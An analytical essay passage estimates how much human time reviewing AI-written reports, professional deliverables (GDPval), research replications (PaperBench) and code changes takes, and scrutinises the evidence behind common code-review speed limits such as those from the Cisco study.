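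Some of the disagreement came from unclear writing. The researchers were often unsure what one system's claims meant, and excluding that system raised the two figures to 75% and 81%. Vague writing therefore makes claim checks less reliable, and probably slower, since the reviewer has to work out what a claim means before checking it.

### Errors between claims, and books

Checking every claim separately can still miss errors that only appear when the claims are combined. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI-written report on social classes in China. The report puts 1% of households in one class, 10% in the next and 45% in a third, and says that the lowest four classes make up about 25%. With the remaining groups, the shares add up to more than 100%. A reviewer who looked up each number could find it plausible and still miss the problem unless they added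 the numbers up.

People also find it hard to agree on such errors. Zhao and colleagues had experts compare pairs of reports on eight criteria, and the experts agreed far less on internal consistency than on any other criterion, even with detailed guidance. To judge consistency, a reviewer has to remember what the report said many pages earlier, so one reviewer may catch a contradiction that another misses.

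The number of comparisons grows quickly when reviewers look for contradictions between documents. In *When Reviews Disagree*, Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions between peer reviews of the same scientific paper. A paper with n reviews has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three reviews make three pairs and six make fifteen. The 8,582 papers in their collection produced about 28,000 pairs. An AI model picked out the pairs that seemed to contain a contradiction before any expert read them, and the final dataset has 800 pairs.

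Book summaries pose a different problem because the book takes far longer to read than the summary. At 238 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes seven hours to read, and a 600-word summary takes two and a half minutes. If three people had to read the novel before checking the summary, they would spend 21 hours in total reading the novel.

Researchers avoid this by recruiting people who have already read the book, as the book-summary study *FABLES* (2024) did. A reviewer who hasn't read it can search for key words to check the name of a character's sister, but not to check a claim such as "she never forgives her brother", which no single passage settles. Someone who knows the whole book can often judge such a claim from memory and then reread a few scenes to check.

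This makes the recorded time a poor guide for anyone who has not read the source. The seven hours of reading still took place, but before the clock started. A manager who asks an AI system to summarise a 100,000-word inquiry report that nobody in the office has read can't check the summary as quickly as a reader of the novel can. (Reviewers could work from summaries of the separate chapters instead, but those may contain errors of their own.)

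### What the extra time buys

Reviewers can agree more when they have criteria. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three trained experts, who compared the quality of reasoning in 200 pairs of AI-written research reports. The experts could prefer either report or call the pair a tie.

They worked under three conditions. In one, they had no criteria and made a single overall comparison. In another, they had general definitions of the eight criteria, such as a clear answer to the question, internal consistency and sufficient evidence. In the third, they had a rubric that an AI model had written for that pair of reports. For each criterion, the rubric gave a question to answer, listed passages to inspect and described a good and a bad report.

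| Guidance | Pairwise agreement | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 70.1% | 0.37 | 53% |
| General criteria | 78.7% | 0.67 | 36% |
| Rubric written for the pair | 81.7% | 0.71 | 37% |

Kappa corrects agreement for chance. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement we would expect if people answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

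Kappa nearly doubled, but raw agreement rose by less than 12 percentage points. Much of this gap arises because chance agreement fell from 53% to 37%. Chance agreement is high when people mostly give the same one or two answers, for instance because they rarely call a tie. If chance agreement had stayed at 53%, the rubric would have raised kappa to 0.61 instead of 0.71. That is still a large improvement, and most of it came from the general criteria, which somebody has to write only once.

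It is less clear whether the experts also became more accurate. The rubric directed all three to the same passages, which may partly explain their agreement, and they may have missed the same problems elsewhere. If the same experts judged each pair under all three conditions, they would also have known the reports better by the last round.

To find out whether slower reviews catch more errors, researchers need texts whose errors they already know. Tufano and colleagues planted faults in code themselves. Zhao and colleagues planted flaws in reports, such as a missing step in an argument, but used them to test AI judges. Timing people as they review the same reports would show how many more flaws they find with an extra half hour.

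Only one expert judged each question in Hwang and colleagues' longer sessions, so the results can't show whether criteria improve agreement between people. They do show that the criteria added information missing from the overall ranking. The AI model's score for how well a report covered the question picked the same winner as the experts' overall ranking in only 25% of pairs. It matched the experts' ratings of coverage in 58% of pairs when they had chosen questions near their field, and in 60% when they had written the questions themselves. A developer can therefore learn very little from an overall ranking about whether a report left something out.

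The gain was uneven. For citation precision, the model agreed with the experts about half the time, whether they ranked the reports overall or checked the citations. The two groups were also small, with 60 and 75 pairs.

The experts were willing to reconsider some of their detailed judgments. Hwang and colleagues took 20 reports with a lot of disagreement and showed the experts 151 passages that they and the model had rated differently for relevance, along with any reasons the model had given. The experts stood by their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the model's answer or decided that either was defensible. Experts who had written the questions switched less often and were more likely to call the difference subjective.

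The experts may have ticked the boxes too quickly the first time, or the model's reasons may have persuaded them to switch to a worse answer. Either way, a passage-by-passage record is less exact than it looks if experts change most of the contested entries after reading a short explanation.

Hwang and colleagues paid about twice as much for detailed judging as for plain ranking. At $31 an hour, the ranking cost about $8 per report, and the version with claims and criteria cost $15.50. Zhao and colleagues paid their annotators about $28 for each pair of reports, or $14 per report. At $31 an hour, $28 would pay for 54 minutes, though pay is only a rough guide to time.

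Plain ranking may be the better choice for someone who only wants to know which of two systems writes better reports. Two experts can rank three reports in the time one expert needs to judge them in detail, and comparing their rankings shows whether they agree. The detailed procedure makes more sense for someone who has to repair a report or rely on its claims, because a ranking doesn't show which sentences are wrong.

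### What papers leave out

Few papers describe their human evaluations well enough for readers to make such comparisons. Mei and colleagues checked the 284 papers in their audit for 20 details that matter when repeating an evaluation. Half the papers gave seven or fewer, even though the audit gave credit for any mention of a detail. Only 52% included the instructions for the judges, and 46% reported how well the judges agreed. About one in ten gave a standard error or another measure of uncertainty. None used a statistical calculation to decide how many texts the judges should read.

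Review times are hard to interpret when papers omit the instructions given to reviewers. In both of Hwang and colleagues' procedures, experts compared three reports, but one procedure took about twice as long as the other. To interpret the papers' figures for agreement, a reader also needs to know how different the texts were and whether the judges could call a tie.

Researchers are also relying on human judges less often. Mei and colleagues, who used AI models to help with the counting, found that 61% of papers on long generated texts at major language-processing conferences included a human evaluation in 2023, compared with 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The time needed to read long outputs may be one reason for the drop, but the counts don't show how much it contributed compared with other possible reasons, such as the growing use of AI judges.

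The audit itself involved reviewing long documents. Three contributors trained for three weeks and then answered questions about five papers. Most of the questions were simple, such as whether the paper reported what it paid its judges. On the yes-or-no questions, the contributors matched the lead authors' answers 81% of the time (kappa 0.51). The team had planned to cover more papers but cut the number because the work was so hard.

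Mei and colleagues offer a sample paragraph as a minimum for reporting a human evaluation. It covers the judges' background, training and agreement but, like the audit, omits annotation time. One more sentence could give the median minutes per text, the average word count and the timing method.

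## Grading professional work and research replications

The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval were written by people in 44 occupations, from lawyers and nurses to film editors, who based them on their own jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, found that experts spent an average of 109 minutes grading a task they had not graded before. Professionals estimated that a task takes 404 minutes to do on average, which gives a review ratio of 109/404, or 27%.

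Both averages cover the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, out of 1,320. Software logged the grading times. The production times are less certain than METR's timed baselines because they are self-reported, though other people in the same occupation checked and sometimes corrected them.

### What a GDPval grader does

The 2026 poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, also called *GDPval*, shows one of the tasks. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide to entering reservations for the club's accommodation, using one document that lists the steps and another that contains screenshots. The guide must be a branded PDF that the whole concierge team can use as a reference.

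The grader works in the same occupation and receives the request, the reference files and two or more finished, unlabeled deliverables. In this case, the grader reads the list of steps, looks through the screenshots, and searches each PDF for missing steps, wrong pictures and bad formatting. The grader then ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing.

Other tasks call for spreadsheets, slides, video or engineering drawings, and about two thirds come with at least one reference file. Graders may therefore spend much of the 109 minutes on material they have to understand before judging the output.

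Graders can sometimes tell who did the work even without labels. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs per task from each model and had three people grade each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, which is less than the average they report, these comparisons would take about a year of full-time work per model.

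Two experts who graded the same output agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one saw a tie and the other saw a winner. Choosing at random between win, tie and loss would score 56%, so experts often disagree even after an hour or more of grading. Agreement was higher for weak models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

### When trying the model saves time

Patwardhan and colleagues use these times to work out whether a professional should try the model first. The professional has the model do the task, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. Let M be the time the model takes, R the review time, H the production time and w the model's win rate, which is how often graders prefer its work to the human's. The expected time is

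M + R + (1 − w)H.

The professional always pays for the model's run and the review, and pays for the full task only when the model loses.

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% in 2025 and was 90 times as fast as the professionals, who took 404 minutes per task. Its own time per task, M, is therefore about 404/90, or 4.5 minutes. With 109 minutes of review and a 61% chance that a professional has to redo the task, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. This saves 44 minutes per task, a speed-up of 1.12 (404/360), so reviewing the work and redoing the failures removes nearly all of the 90-fold advantage.

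Trying the model first saves time if M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H, which simplifies to w > (M + R)/H. M and R add up to 113.5 minutes and H is 404 minutes, so the break-even win rate is 28%. This is the earlier condition for delegation, that the review ratio must be smaller than the success rate, with the model's running time added. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so professionals who tried it first would have needed about 15% longer than if they had done the work themselves.

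If the professional reviewed every output and accepted all of them, the formula would give an expected time of 113.5 minutes, which would limit the speed-up to 404/113.5, or about 3.6. A faster model would barely raise this limit, because M accounts for only 4.5 of the 113.5 minutes. Raising it further would require shorter reviews, or no review for some outputs.

A professional can also ask the model to try again after a failure. If every attempt has the same 39% chance of success, the professional needs 1/0.39, or about 2.6, attempts on average. Each attempt takes 113.5 minutes, so the total is 291 minutes and the speed-up is 1.39.

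That assumes a model that failed a task once is as likely as before to succeed on the next attempt. If GPT-5 instead always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed the rest, a second attempt would be useless. Allowing one before doing the task by hand would raise the expected time to 429 minutes, which is longer than doing everything unaided, compared with 333 minutes if attempts were independent. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional can also learn from the first failure and write a better request, which would help the second attempt. Real tasks probably fall somewhere between these cases.

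### The same calculation with a 2026 model

Win rates on GDPval have risen a lot since 2025. The best model in the original study won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The following calculation is new, not OpenAI's. It uses 84.9% in the formula and keeps the 2025 values for everything else, including the 4.5 minutes of model time. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.151 × 404, or 175 minutes, so the speed-up is about 2.3. Review takes up 62% of the expected time, compared with 30% for GPT-5.

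If GPT-5.5 needed half an hour per task instead of 4.5 minutes, the speed-up would be 2.0. Ties affect the result more, because the formula defines w as the share of outright wins, while the 84.9% includes ties, which Epoch AI notes the public leaderboard reports as a separate measure. If 15 percentage points were ties, the strict win rate would be about 70% and the speed-up 1.7. But someone deciding whether to use a deliverable has little reason to redo one that is as good as a professional's, so counting ties seems closer to the purpose of the formula.

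GPT-5.5 is no longer the newest model, but comparable scores for its successors are hard to find. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article (2026) on that model's test scores. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* covers newer models but ranks them by Elo rating, with one of DeepSeek's models fixed at 1600. These ratings compare models with each other, so they can't replace a win rate against professionals.

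Some evidence links GDPval scores to how people use the models at work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that OpenAI's economists compared 19 types of business department and found a correlation of 0.34 between gains on GDPval and growth in the use of its strongest models. This correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments, so other factors explain most of it.

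### How much the result depends on the inputs

The 109-minute average could be too long or too short for an ordinary review, but it is probably too long for a manager who commissioned the work. A GDPval grader starts without knowing the task, studies at least two deliverables and writes down reasons, whereas the manager reads one deliverable and already knows what it is for. The average also includes only each expert's first grading of a task, and someone who reviews the same kind of report every week will get faster.

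On the other hand, the grader has a professional's version to compare with. If the two spreadsheets give different totals, the grader knows at once that one is wrong and where to look. A manager with a single spreadsheet has to find the error without that clue and may miss it. Graders also don't face the consequences of accepting bad work, so they may check less carefully than someone who will sign the document.

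The production time is uncertain too. A table in the same paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for the same 220 tasks, instead of 404 minutes. The table seems to average several experts' estimates for each task, while the 404 minutes come from times that the task authors reported. The table's mean is well above its median of five hours because a few tasks take up to 100 hours.

Self-reports can also be too high. If the GDPval professionals overstated their times by 38%, as online workers did in the research that Huang and colleagues cite, the true production time would be 293 minutes.

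| Assumption | Review ratio | Break-even win rate | Speed-up at 39% (GPT-5) | Speed-up at 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published times | 27% | 28% | 1.12 | 2.3 |
| Production time of 9.49 hours | 19% | 20% | 1.24 | 2.9 |
| Production time overstated by 38% | 37% | 39% | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| Review takes half as long | 13% | 15% | 1.32 | 3.4 |

Only the 1.12 figure comes from Patwardhan and colleagues. If the production times were overstated, GPT-5 would have saved no time, so its small gain is within the uncertainty of the inputs. A model that wins or ties 84.9% of the time saves time in every row. Halving the review time also increases the gain far more for the stronger model, because so much of the weaker model's work has to be redone.

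Another problem is that the calculation multiplies the average failure rate by the average production time, even though Patwardhan and colleagues found that models win less often on longer tasks. The professional therefore has to redo long tasks more often than short ones.

Suppose half the tasks take 2 hours and the other half take about 11.5 hours, which keeps the average at 404 minutes. If GPT-5 wins 50% of the short tasks and 28% of the long ones, its overall win rate is still 39%. But the expected time spent redoing tasks rises from 246 to 278 minutes, and the speed-up falls from 1.12 to 1.03. A professional who knew this could do better by using the model only for the short tasks, provided those tasks also take less time to review.

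The formula also leaves out the time supervisors spend reviewing professionals' work, as they do in many organisations, and this understates the speed-up from using the model. If that review also took 109 minutes, the task would take 513 minutes without AI and about 426 with GPT-5, a speed-up of 1.20.

### What counts as good enough

The choice of which outputs to redo may matter more than any of these corrections. A deliverable can lose to an experienced professional's and still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine GPT-5 outputs that had lost. These experts rated about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic and thought 23% were better than the professional's version. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker.

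GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so bad and catastrophic outputs made up at most 18% of the total. If a professional redid only those, the expected time would be 185 minutes and the speed-up would be 2.2 times, almost as much as GPT-5.5 achieves when the professional redoes every output that loses its comparison. Someone who needs the highest-quality work and someone who needs a usable draft can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

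The formula also assumes that the reviewer always makes the right decision. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs as catastrophic, a category that includes giving the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. That is nearly 2% of all its outputs. If reviewers missed a quarter of these catastrophic outputs, roughly one task in 220 would end with a catastrophic error.

Trying GPT-5 first saves about 160 hours over 220 tasks. One missed error that creates more than 160 hours of extra work would cancel the whole saving, and an error in a field such as medicine or law could easily do that. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation doesn't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

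### Grading attempts to replicate research

Reviewing a large research project can take far longer than 109 minutes. In Starace, Jaffe and colleagues' *PaperBench* (2025), another OpenAI benchmark, AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. In preliminary experiments, experts grading attempts by hand took on the order of tens of hours per paper.

The agent has to write all the code and provide a script that runs the experiments. The researchers run the script on a fresh computer to separate real results from numbers the agent typed in. The grader then marks the attempt against a rubric the researchers wrote with one of the paper's authors.

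Each rubric is a tree that splits the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, until each can be marked as a pass or a fail. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements. The average is 416 per paper, and the number ranges from 69 to 1,963.

There are three kinds of items. For the first, the grader reads the source code to see whether it implements a method correctly. For example, to check whether the code sorts rewards into 32 bins as the paper describes, the grader has to find the right function and compare it with the paper. For the second, the grader checks the script, the code and the log to see whether an experiment ran. For the third, the grader looks through the log and the output files for evidence that the results match the paper's, such as a lower score when one part of a method is removed.

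Starace and colleagues kept splitting requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could judge each one in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per item, the average rubric would take 104 hours to grade. Grading it in 20 to 40 hours would allow about three to six minutes per item. Some items are much quicker, because one look at a log can settle many of them. In the longest rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 items are about whether particular parts of the experiments ran.

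The grading time is only a rough figure. In a chart comparing the cost of human and AI judges, Starace and colleagues assume 12 hours of expert work per paper, which is at best the low end of "tens of hours". At their rate of $100 an hour, 12 hours would cost $1,200 and 30 hours would cost $3,000. An AI judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $66 per attempt. The researchers used AI judges for their main results. Grading all 646 runs by hand, at 20 hours each, would have taken one person more than six years of full-time work.

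Writing the rubrics also took many tens of hours per paper, which the grading time doesn't include. A reviewer who receives a one-off research project from an agent has no rubric, so they must either write one or decide while reading what the project should have contained.

The grading time can't be compared with the time taken to complete a replication, because nobody in the study finished one. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning, and collected three attempts to replicate each of four papers. After a week, they extended only the best attempt at each paper. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged a score of 41.4% after 48 hours.

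If grading one of these 48-hour attempts took 24 hours, the review would take half as long as the work. That ratio doesn't apply to a complete replication, which would take longer than 48 hours. The 48 hours also include time when experiments ran unattended, perhaps overnight, and participants could use AI assistants. Even so, checking a replication item by item seems to take a much larger share of the production time than the 27% for GDPval. Grading can also take longer than the AI's own work, since the agents in the main experiment had at most 12 hours.

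A GDPval grader makes one overall choice between deliverables, while a PaperBench grader makes hundreds of separate decisions. Someone who only wants to know whether a replication supports the paper's main claim could skip most of the PaperBench rubric, but anyone planning to build on the code would want to know about every part that doesn't work.

### Checklists and client standards

Rubrics for shorter professional tasks are more manageable. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,346 tasks in fields such as finance, law and education. One task is to compare two defence companies for a credit-rating committee, using figures from their annual reports. Most rubrics have 15 to 40 checkpoints, and the average is 17.

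For each checkpoint, an expert decides whether the AI's answer meets it and writes down why. A group of senior experts then checks these judgments. Because this is so laborious, Liu and colleagues did it for only 245 of the tasks, which still required about 4,200 judgments with written reasons. At an illustrative two minutes per judgment, marking one answer would take 34 minutes and marking all 245 would take 139 hours, not counting the second check.

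The experts marked answers from only one model, GPT-5. An AI judge then scored other models' answers to the same tasks, using the experts' marks and reasons as an example. Human review time therefore stays the same however many models the researchers test, but the scoring is less accurate. When the AI judge compared answers, it agreed with the experts 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed, which means 76% agreement if every comparison counts as one or the other.

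The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler standard. It gives AI agents real projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find them at least as good. This is closer to a client's decision than a GDPval win is, because work that only matches the freelancer's counts as a success. However, the evaluators can see the freelancer's version, which a client who gave the job to an AI agent would not have.

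## Reading code changes written by people

Guides to code review often recommend reading 200 to 400 lines at a time, going no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. This advice comes mainly from a study that a software vendor ran at Cisco, which ended in 2006. The study uses the inspection rate, which is the number of lines examined per hour of active review.

### Formal inspections and tool-based reviews

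Formal code review began with meetings. In 1976, Michael Fagan published a study of inspections at IBM. According to *Five Types of Review*, a chapter of a book from the review-tool company SmartBear, Fagan tried many variations and arrived at a procedure for reviewing up to 250 lines.

In a formal inspection, a moderator first checks that the code is ready and schedules the meetings. The author presents the code to a group of three to six people, who then read it on their own. When they meet again, one of them explains the code to the others. This person has read the code only to understand it, so the author can often spot a defect when the explanation differs from what the author intended. The group logs each defect with its location, severity and type. The author then fixes the defects alone, and a reviewer verifies the fixes. If more defects turn up, the inspection starts again.

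SmartBear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* says the average formal inspection takes nine hours per 200 lines of code. If that is the total for everyone involved, the group covers about 22 lines per person-hour. Four participants would each spend two and a quarter hours on the 200 lines, a rate of about 89 lines per hour.

More reviewers don't necessarily find more defects. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large*, from the 1990s, covers 88 inspections by experienced developers. The researchers randomly varied whether a team had one, two or four reviewers, whether one or two teams inspected the code, and whether the code's author had to repair defects between the two teams' inspections. None of this significantly changed how well reviewers detected defects, but some combinations made inspections take far more calendar time. With only 88 inspections, the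 researchers could have missed a modest benefit from extra reviewers.

Most teams now review code in a web tool, without a meeting. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes the usual steps. The author uploads a small change with a description and chooses reviewers, and the tool notifies them. Each reviewer compares the new code with the old version at a time that suits them, comments on particular lines and talks with the author about any problems. The reviewers then accept the change, reject it or ask for rework, which starts another round.

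Teams differ in how many reviewers have to finish reading a change. At Meta, a change can move on to further testing once one reviewer accepts it. At Cisco, all the reviewers had to agree that no defects remained, so total active time grew with each person the author invited.

SmartBear claims in a white paper that the reviews at Cisco took 6.5 hours less on average than formal inspections and found just as many bugs. If a formal inspection takes nine hours, the reviews took 2.5 hours, or 28% of the time, although the same white paper also claims a fifth or less. But as Conley points out in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, nobody formally inspected the same code for comparison. The saving in time is plausible because there were no meetings, but the claim about bugs has much weaker support.

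### What counts as a line

Suppose a developer edits a 1,000-line file by adding 40 lines, modifying 10 and removing 20, and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on the change. The inspection rate is 280 lines an hour if we count only the 70 edited lines, but about 4,000 if we count the whole file.

Collaborator, the tool that Cisco used, now reports both the number of lines that the author added, modified or removed and the total number of lines in the uploaded files, according to SmartBear's *Metrics*, a manual page for the 2026 version. Both counts include comments and blank lines. Jason Cohen, who founded Smart Bear, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that reviewers often find a problem in a comment or ask for a better one.

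The rate also depends on whose time we count. Suppose two reviewers each spend 30 minutes on a 300-line change, and the author spends another 30 minutes answering them and fixing defects. Each reviewer went through the code at 600 lines an hour. SmartBear's manual defines the rate as lines divided by everyone's time, including the author's, which gives 200 lines an hour. In an answer on the company's user forum about 13 years ago, nlterry said that only the reviewers' time counts, which gives 300 lines an hour. So a team could believe it was well within a limit of 500 lines an hour while every reviewer was exceeding it.

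Collaborator estimates active time from people's activity in the browser. It checks for activity every 15 seconds and stops counting time after five minutes without any. Like other ways of removing idle time, this also removes some thinking time.

SmartBear based its method on a trial in which developers timed their reviews with stopwatches while a server logged their activity. It reports that the resulting formula has an error of around 15%. But it also says the stopwatch times were erratic, because people forgot to start or stop the watch and then made up numbers. If the times were that unreliable, a comparison with them can't show that the formula is accurate to within 15%.

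### The study at Cisco

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises a ten-month study of 50 developers working on Cisco's conferencing software MeetingPlace. The developers had to get every code change reviewed before adding it to the code base. They completed 2,500 reviews, and the review tool Collaborator recorded the number of lines, person-hours and defects.

The main measure was defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. Density fell sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines, so the article recommends 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the maximum. Density was also lower in faster reviews. The article concludes that nobody should review faster than 400–500 lines an hour, and that someone going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all. SmartBear's manual gives 800 instead of 1,000, and suggests 100 lines an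 hour for complex code.

The article derives its one-hour limit from the other two limits, which are 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour. This doesn't follow, because someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour takes two hours and stays within both limits. The article also refers to other studies in which concentration drops after 60–90 minutes, and Conley reports that the full chapter on the study describes a stark drop in effectiveness after about an hour.

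Fatigue is only one possible reason for that drop. Reviewers probably find the obvious defects first, so they would find fewer in the second hour even if they stayed alert. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving tired reviewers new code and having rested reviewers take over the old code. A break should help if tiredness is the problem, but if the remaining defects are just harder to find, reviewers need more time and a strict 90-minute limit could do harm.

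SmartBear also recommends spending at least five minutes on any change, even a single line, because one line can affect the whole program. Five minutes for one line is an inspection rate of 12 lines an hour, so rates for very small changes are a poor measure of how fast people read.

### Do faster reviewers miss more?

According to Conley, the analysts didn't trust the defect records in the database, so they read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted each code change that a review had prompted as a defect. They found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines. There were no defects in 61% of the reviews, and the density in the rest ranged evenly from 10 to 130 per 1,000 lines.

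Reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found a below-average number of defects per line in 87% of cases, compared with about 68% of reviews at all speeds. The 68% is an estimate that combines the 61% of reviews that found no defects with nearly a fifth of the others, if their densities really were spread evenly. Fast reviews therefore did find fewer defects per line, but the difference is smaller than the 87% alone suggests.

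We should expect some difference like this even if fast reviewers find just as many defects per hour. Defect density is the number of defects found per hour divided by the thousands of lines read per hour. AgileConnection's article advises teams to expect about 15 defects an hour. If two reviewers both find defects at that rate, the one who reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 per 1,000 lines, and the one who reads 1,000 lines an hour finds 15.

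The lower density of defects found still matters to someone who needs a particular change to be correct, because more defects stay in the code. But this calculation doesn't show a speed at which reviewing suddenly stops working. Going from 100 to 200 lines an hour halves the density, and so does going from 500 to 1,000.

The chapter's claim that reviewers find defects at a constant rate is also doubtful. It's based on the fact that 94% of reviews, regardless of size, found fewer than 20 defects an hour. But 61% of the sampled reviews found no defects at all, which also puts them below 20 an hour.

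Finding defects also slows reviewers down. Suppose two 300-line changes each take 45 minutes to read. One has no defects, so its inspection rate is 400 lines an hour. The other has six defects that take three minutes each to describe and discuss, which adds 18 minutes and lowers the rate to 286. A chart of defect density against speed would show more defects found in the slower review, even though the reviewer read both changes equally carefully. This effect could be large, since reviewers without AI help in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues spent 12 of their 42 minutes writing comments.

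Another problem is that nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained, so the study can't support the claim in SmartBear's white paper that people who follow its limits on size and time will find 70–90% of the defects. The same paper defines defect density as how many defects reviewers find, "not how many there are".

A low defect density can mean either clean code or a poor review. In some reviews, the code's authors had added notes to guide the reviewers, who found hardly any defects. The analysts read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley thought it more likely that the notes had made reviewers less critical.

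The vendor, SmartBear, also had a commercial interest in the results. Its customer testimonial page, *Cisco Systems + Collaborator*, presents them as joint findings with Cisco and recommends the product. This is a good reason to doubt the claim that tool-based reviews match formal inspections, since that claim helps sell the tool, but less reason to doubt the advice to review slowly.

### What the 3.2 million lines might be

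According to AgileConnection, the 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review. That is more than three times the recommended maximum. At 300–500 lines an hour, an average review would take 2.6 to 4.3 hours, or at least two 90-minute sittings.

A few very large reviews may have raised the average. If 2,400 of the reviews covered 200 lines each, the other 100 would need to average 27,200 lines to reach the total of 3.2 million. Imported libraries or machine-generated files can be that long. The typical review could then easily fit the advice, while most of the lines could come from reviews in which nobody read every line.

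Alternatively, the figure may count every line of every uploaded file. If it counts only edited lines, the 50 developers would have edited an average of 64,000 lines each in ten months, or about 300 every working day. That seems too many, especially since Cisco required a review for every bug fix, and bug fixes often change only a few lines. Cohen's advice to Dr. Dobb's to include "all lines in a file" also suggests that the figure counts whole files, although Cohen was explaining why to count comments, not whether to count unedited code.

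I think whole files are the more likely explanation, but neither the summaries of the study nor the manual settles the question. Both explanations could be true.

If the charts behind the Cisco advice also counted whole files, and authors had edited a quarter of the lines, then 300–500 lines an hour would mean only 75–125 edited lines an hour. Developers today usually see the number of edited lines when they open a pull request. If they apply the Cisco limits to that number, they could be going four times as fast as the reviewers behind those limits.

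### Better evidence on speed

Stronger evidence comes from developers who reviewed their own programs. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers log their time and defects at every stage. The logs include defects found later in testing, so researchers can estimate what share of defects a review caught, though the estimate leaves out any that nobody ever found.

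Review speed affected the share of defects found even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for the developers' ability and other factors. Developers who reviewed at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two thirds in design reviews. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also uses data from courses in the method, gives a lower figure for design reviews, which caught 53% of the defects that developers had introduced during design.

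Even slow reviews therefore miss many defects. The reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment did about as well with code written by other people, finding a median of half the planted faults.

Kemerer and Paulk didn't assign speeds at random, so a developer may have slowed down because a program was full of mistakes, and controlling for ability doesn't remove that effect. Developers who review their own code also know what it is supposed to do, so they should be faster than a colleague, but they can easily repeat the misunderstanding that caused a defect. The 200-line rate is therefore a rough guide for reviewing other people's code.

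Poor preparation also seems to let defects through. In *Systematic Improvement of Technical Reviews in Large-Scale Systems Development*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues report an analysis of causes that traced 66% of the defects it examined to flawed reviews. Those defects took up 73% of the effort spent on fixing bugs. Some of the reviews had never taken place or were incomplete, and in others the reviewers had prepared too little. But a review's flaws are easier to see once a bug has appeared, and the analysis couldn't include equally hurried reviews of code that turned out to be fine.

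Newer studies have far more data but rarely measure reading speed. Duerschmid, in *Modern Code Review*, cites a 2025 study of 212,687 pull requests in 82 open-source projects, in which pull requests of 200 to 400 lines contained 66–75% of the defects that reviewers detected. Duerschmid takes this as support for the 400-line limit, but the percentage depends on how much of the code was in pull requests of that size. If they contained 70% of the reviewed lines, we would expect them to contain about 70% of the detected defects even if size made no difference to reviewers. A better comparison would have reviewers read the same code in small and large pieces.

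### A 3,000-line change

At 300 lines an hour, a 3,000-line change takes ten hours to review. That is seven 90-minute sittings or ten one-hour sittings. If a person can manage only about two hours a day of work this intense, as the developers in the CESAW dataset did, the review takes a working week. A second reviewer working in parallel would double the total to 20 person-hours but add no calendar time.

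| Inspection rate | Where it comes from | Time for 3,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 22 lines per person-hour | SmartBear's average for formal inspections | 135 person-hours |
| 200 lines an hour | Upper limit in Kemerer and Paulk | 15 hours |
| 300–500 lines an hour | Advice from the Cisco study | 6–10 hours |
| 1,000 lines an hour | Speed at which AgileConnection assumes nobody is reading | 3 hours |

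The formal inspection looks especially slow because its figure adds up the time of everyone in the group, while the other three rows are for one reviewer. Those three rows also assume that the 3,000 lines are edited lines and that the reviewer needs little time for the surrounding code. All the rates come from code that people wrote, so they may not hold for AI-written changes.

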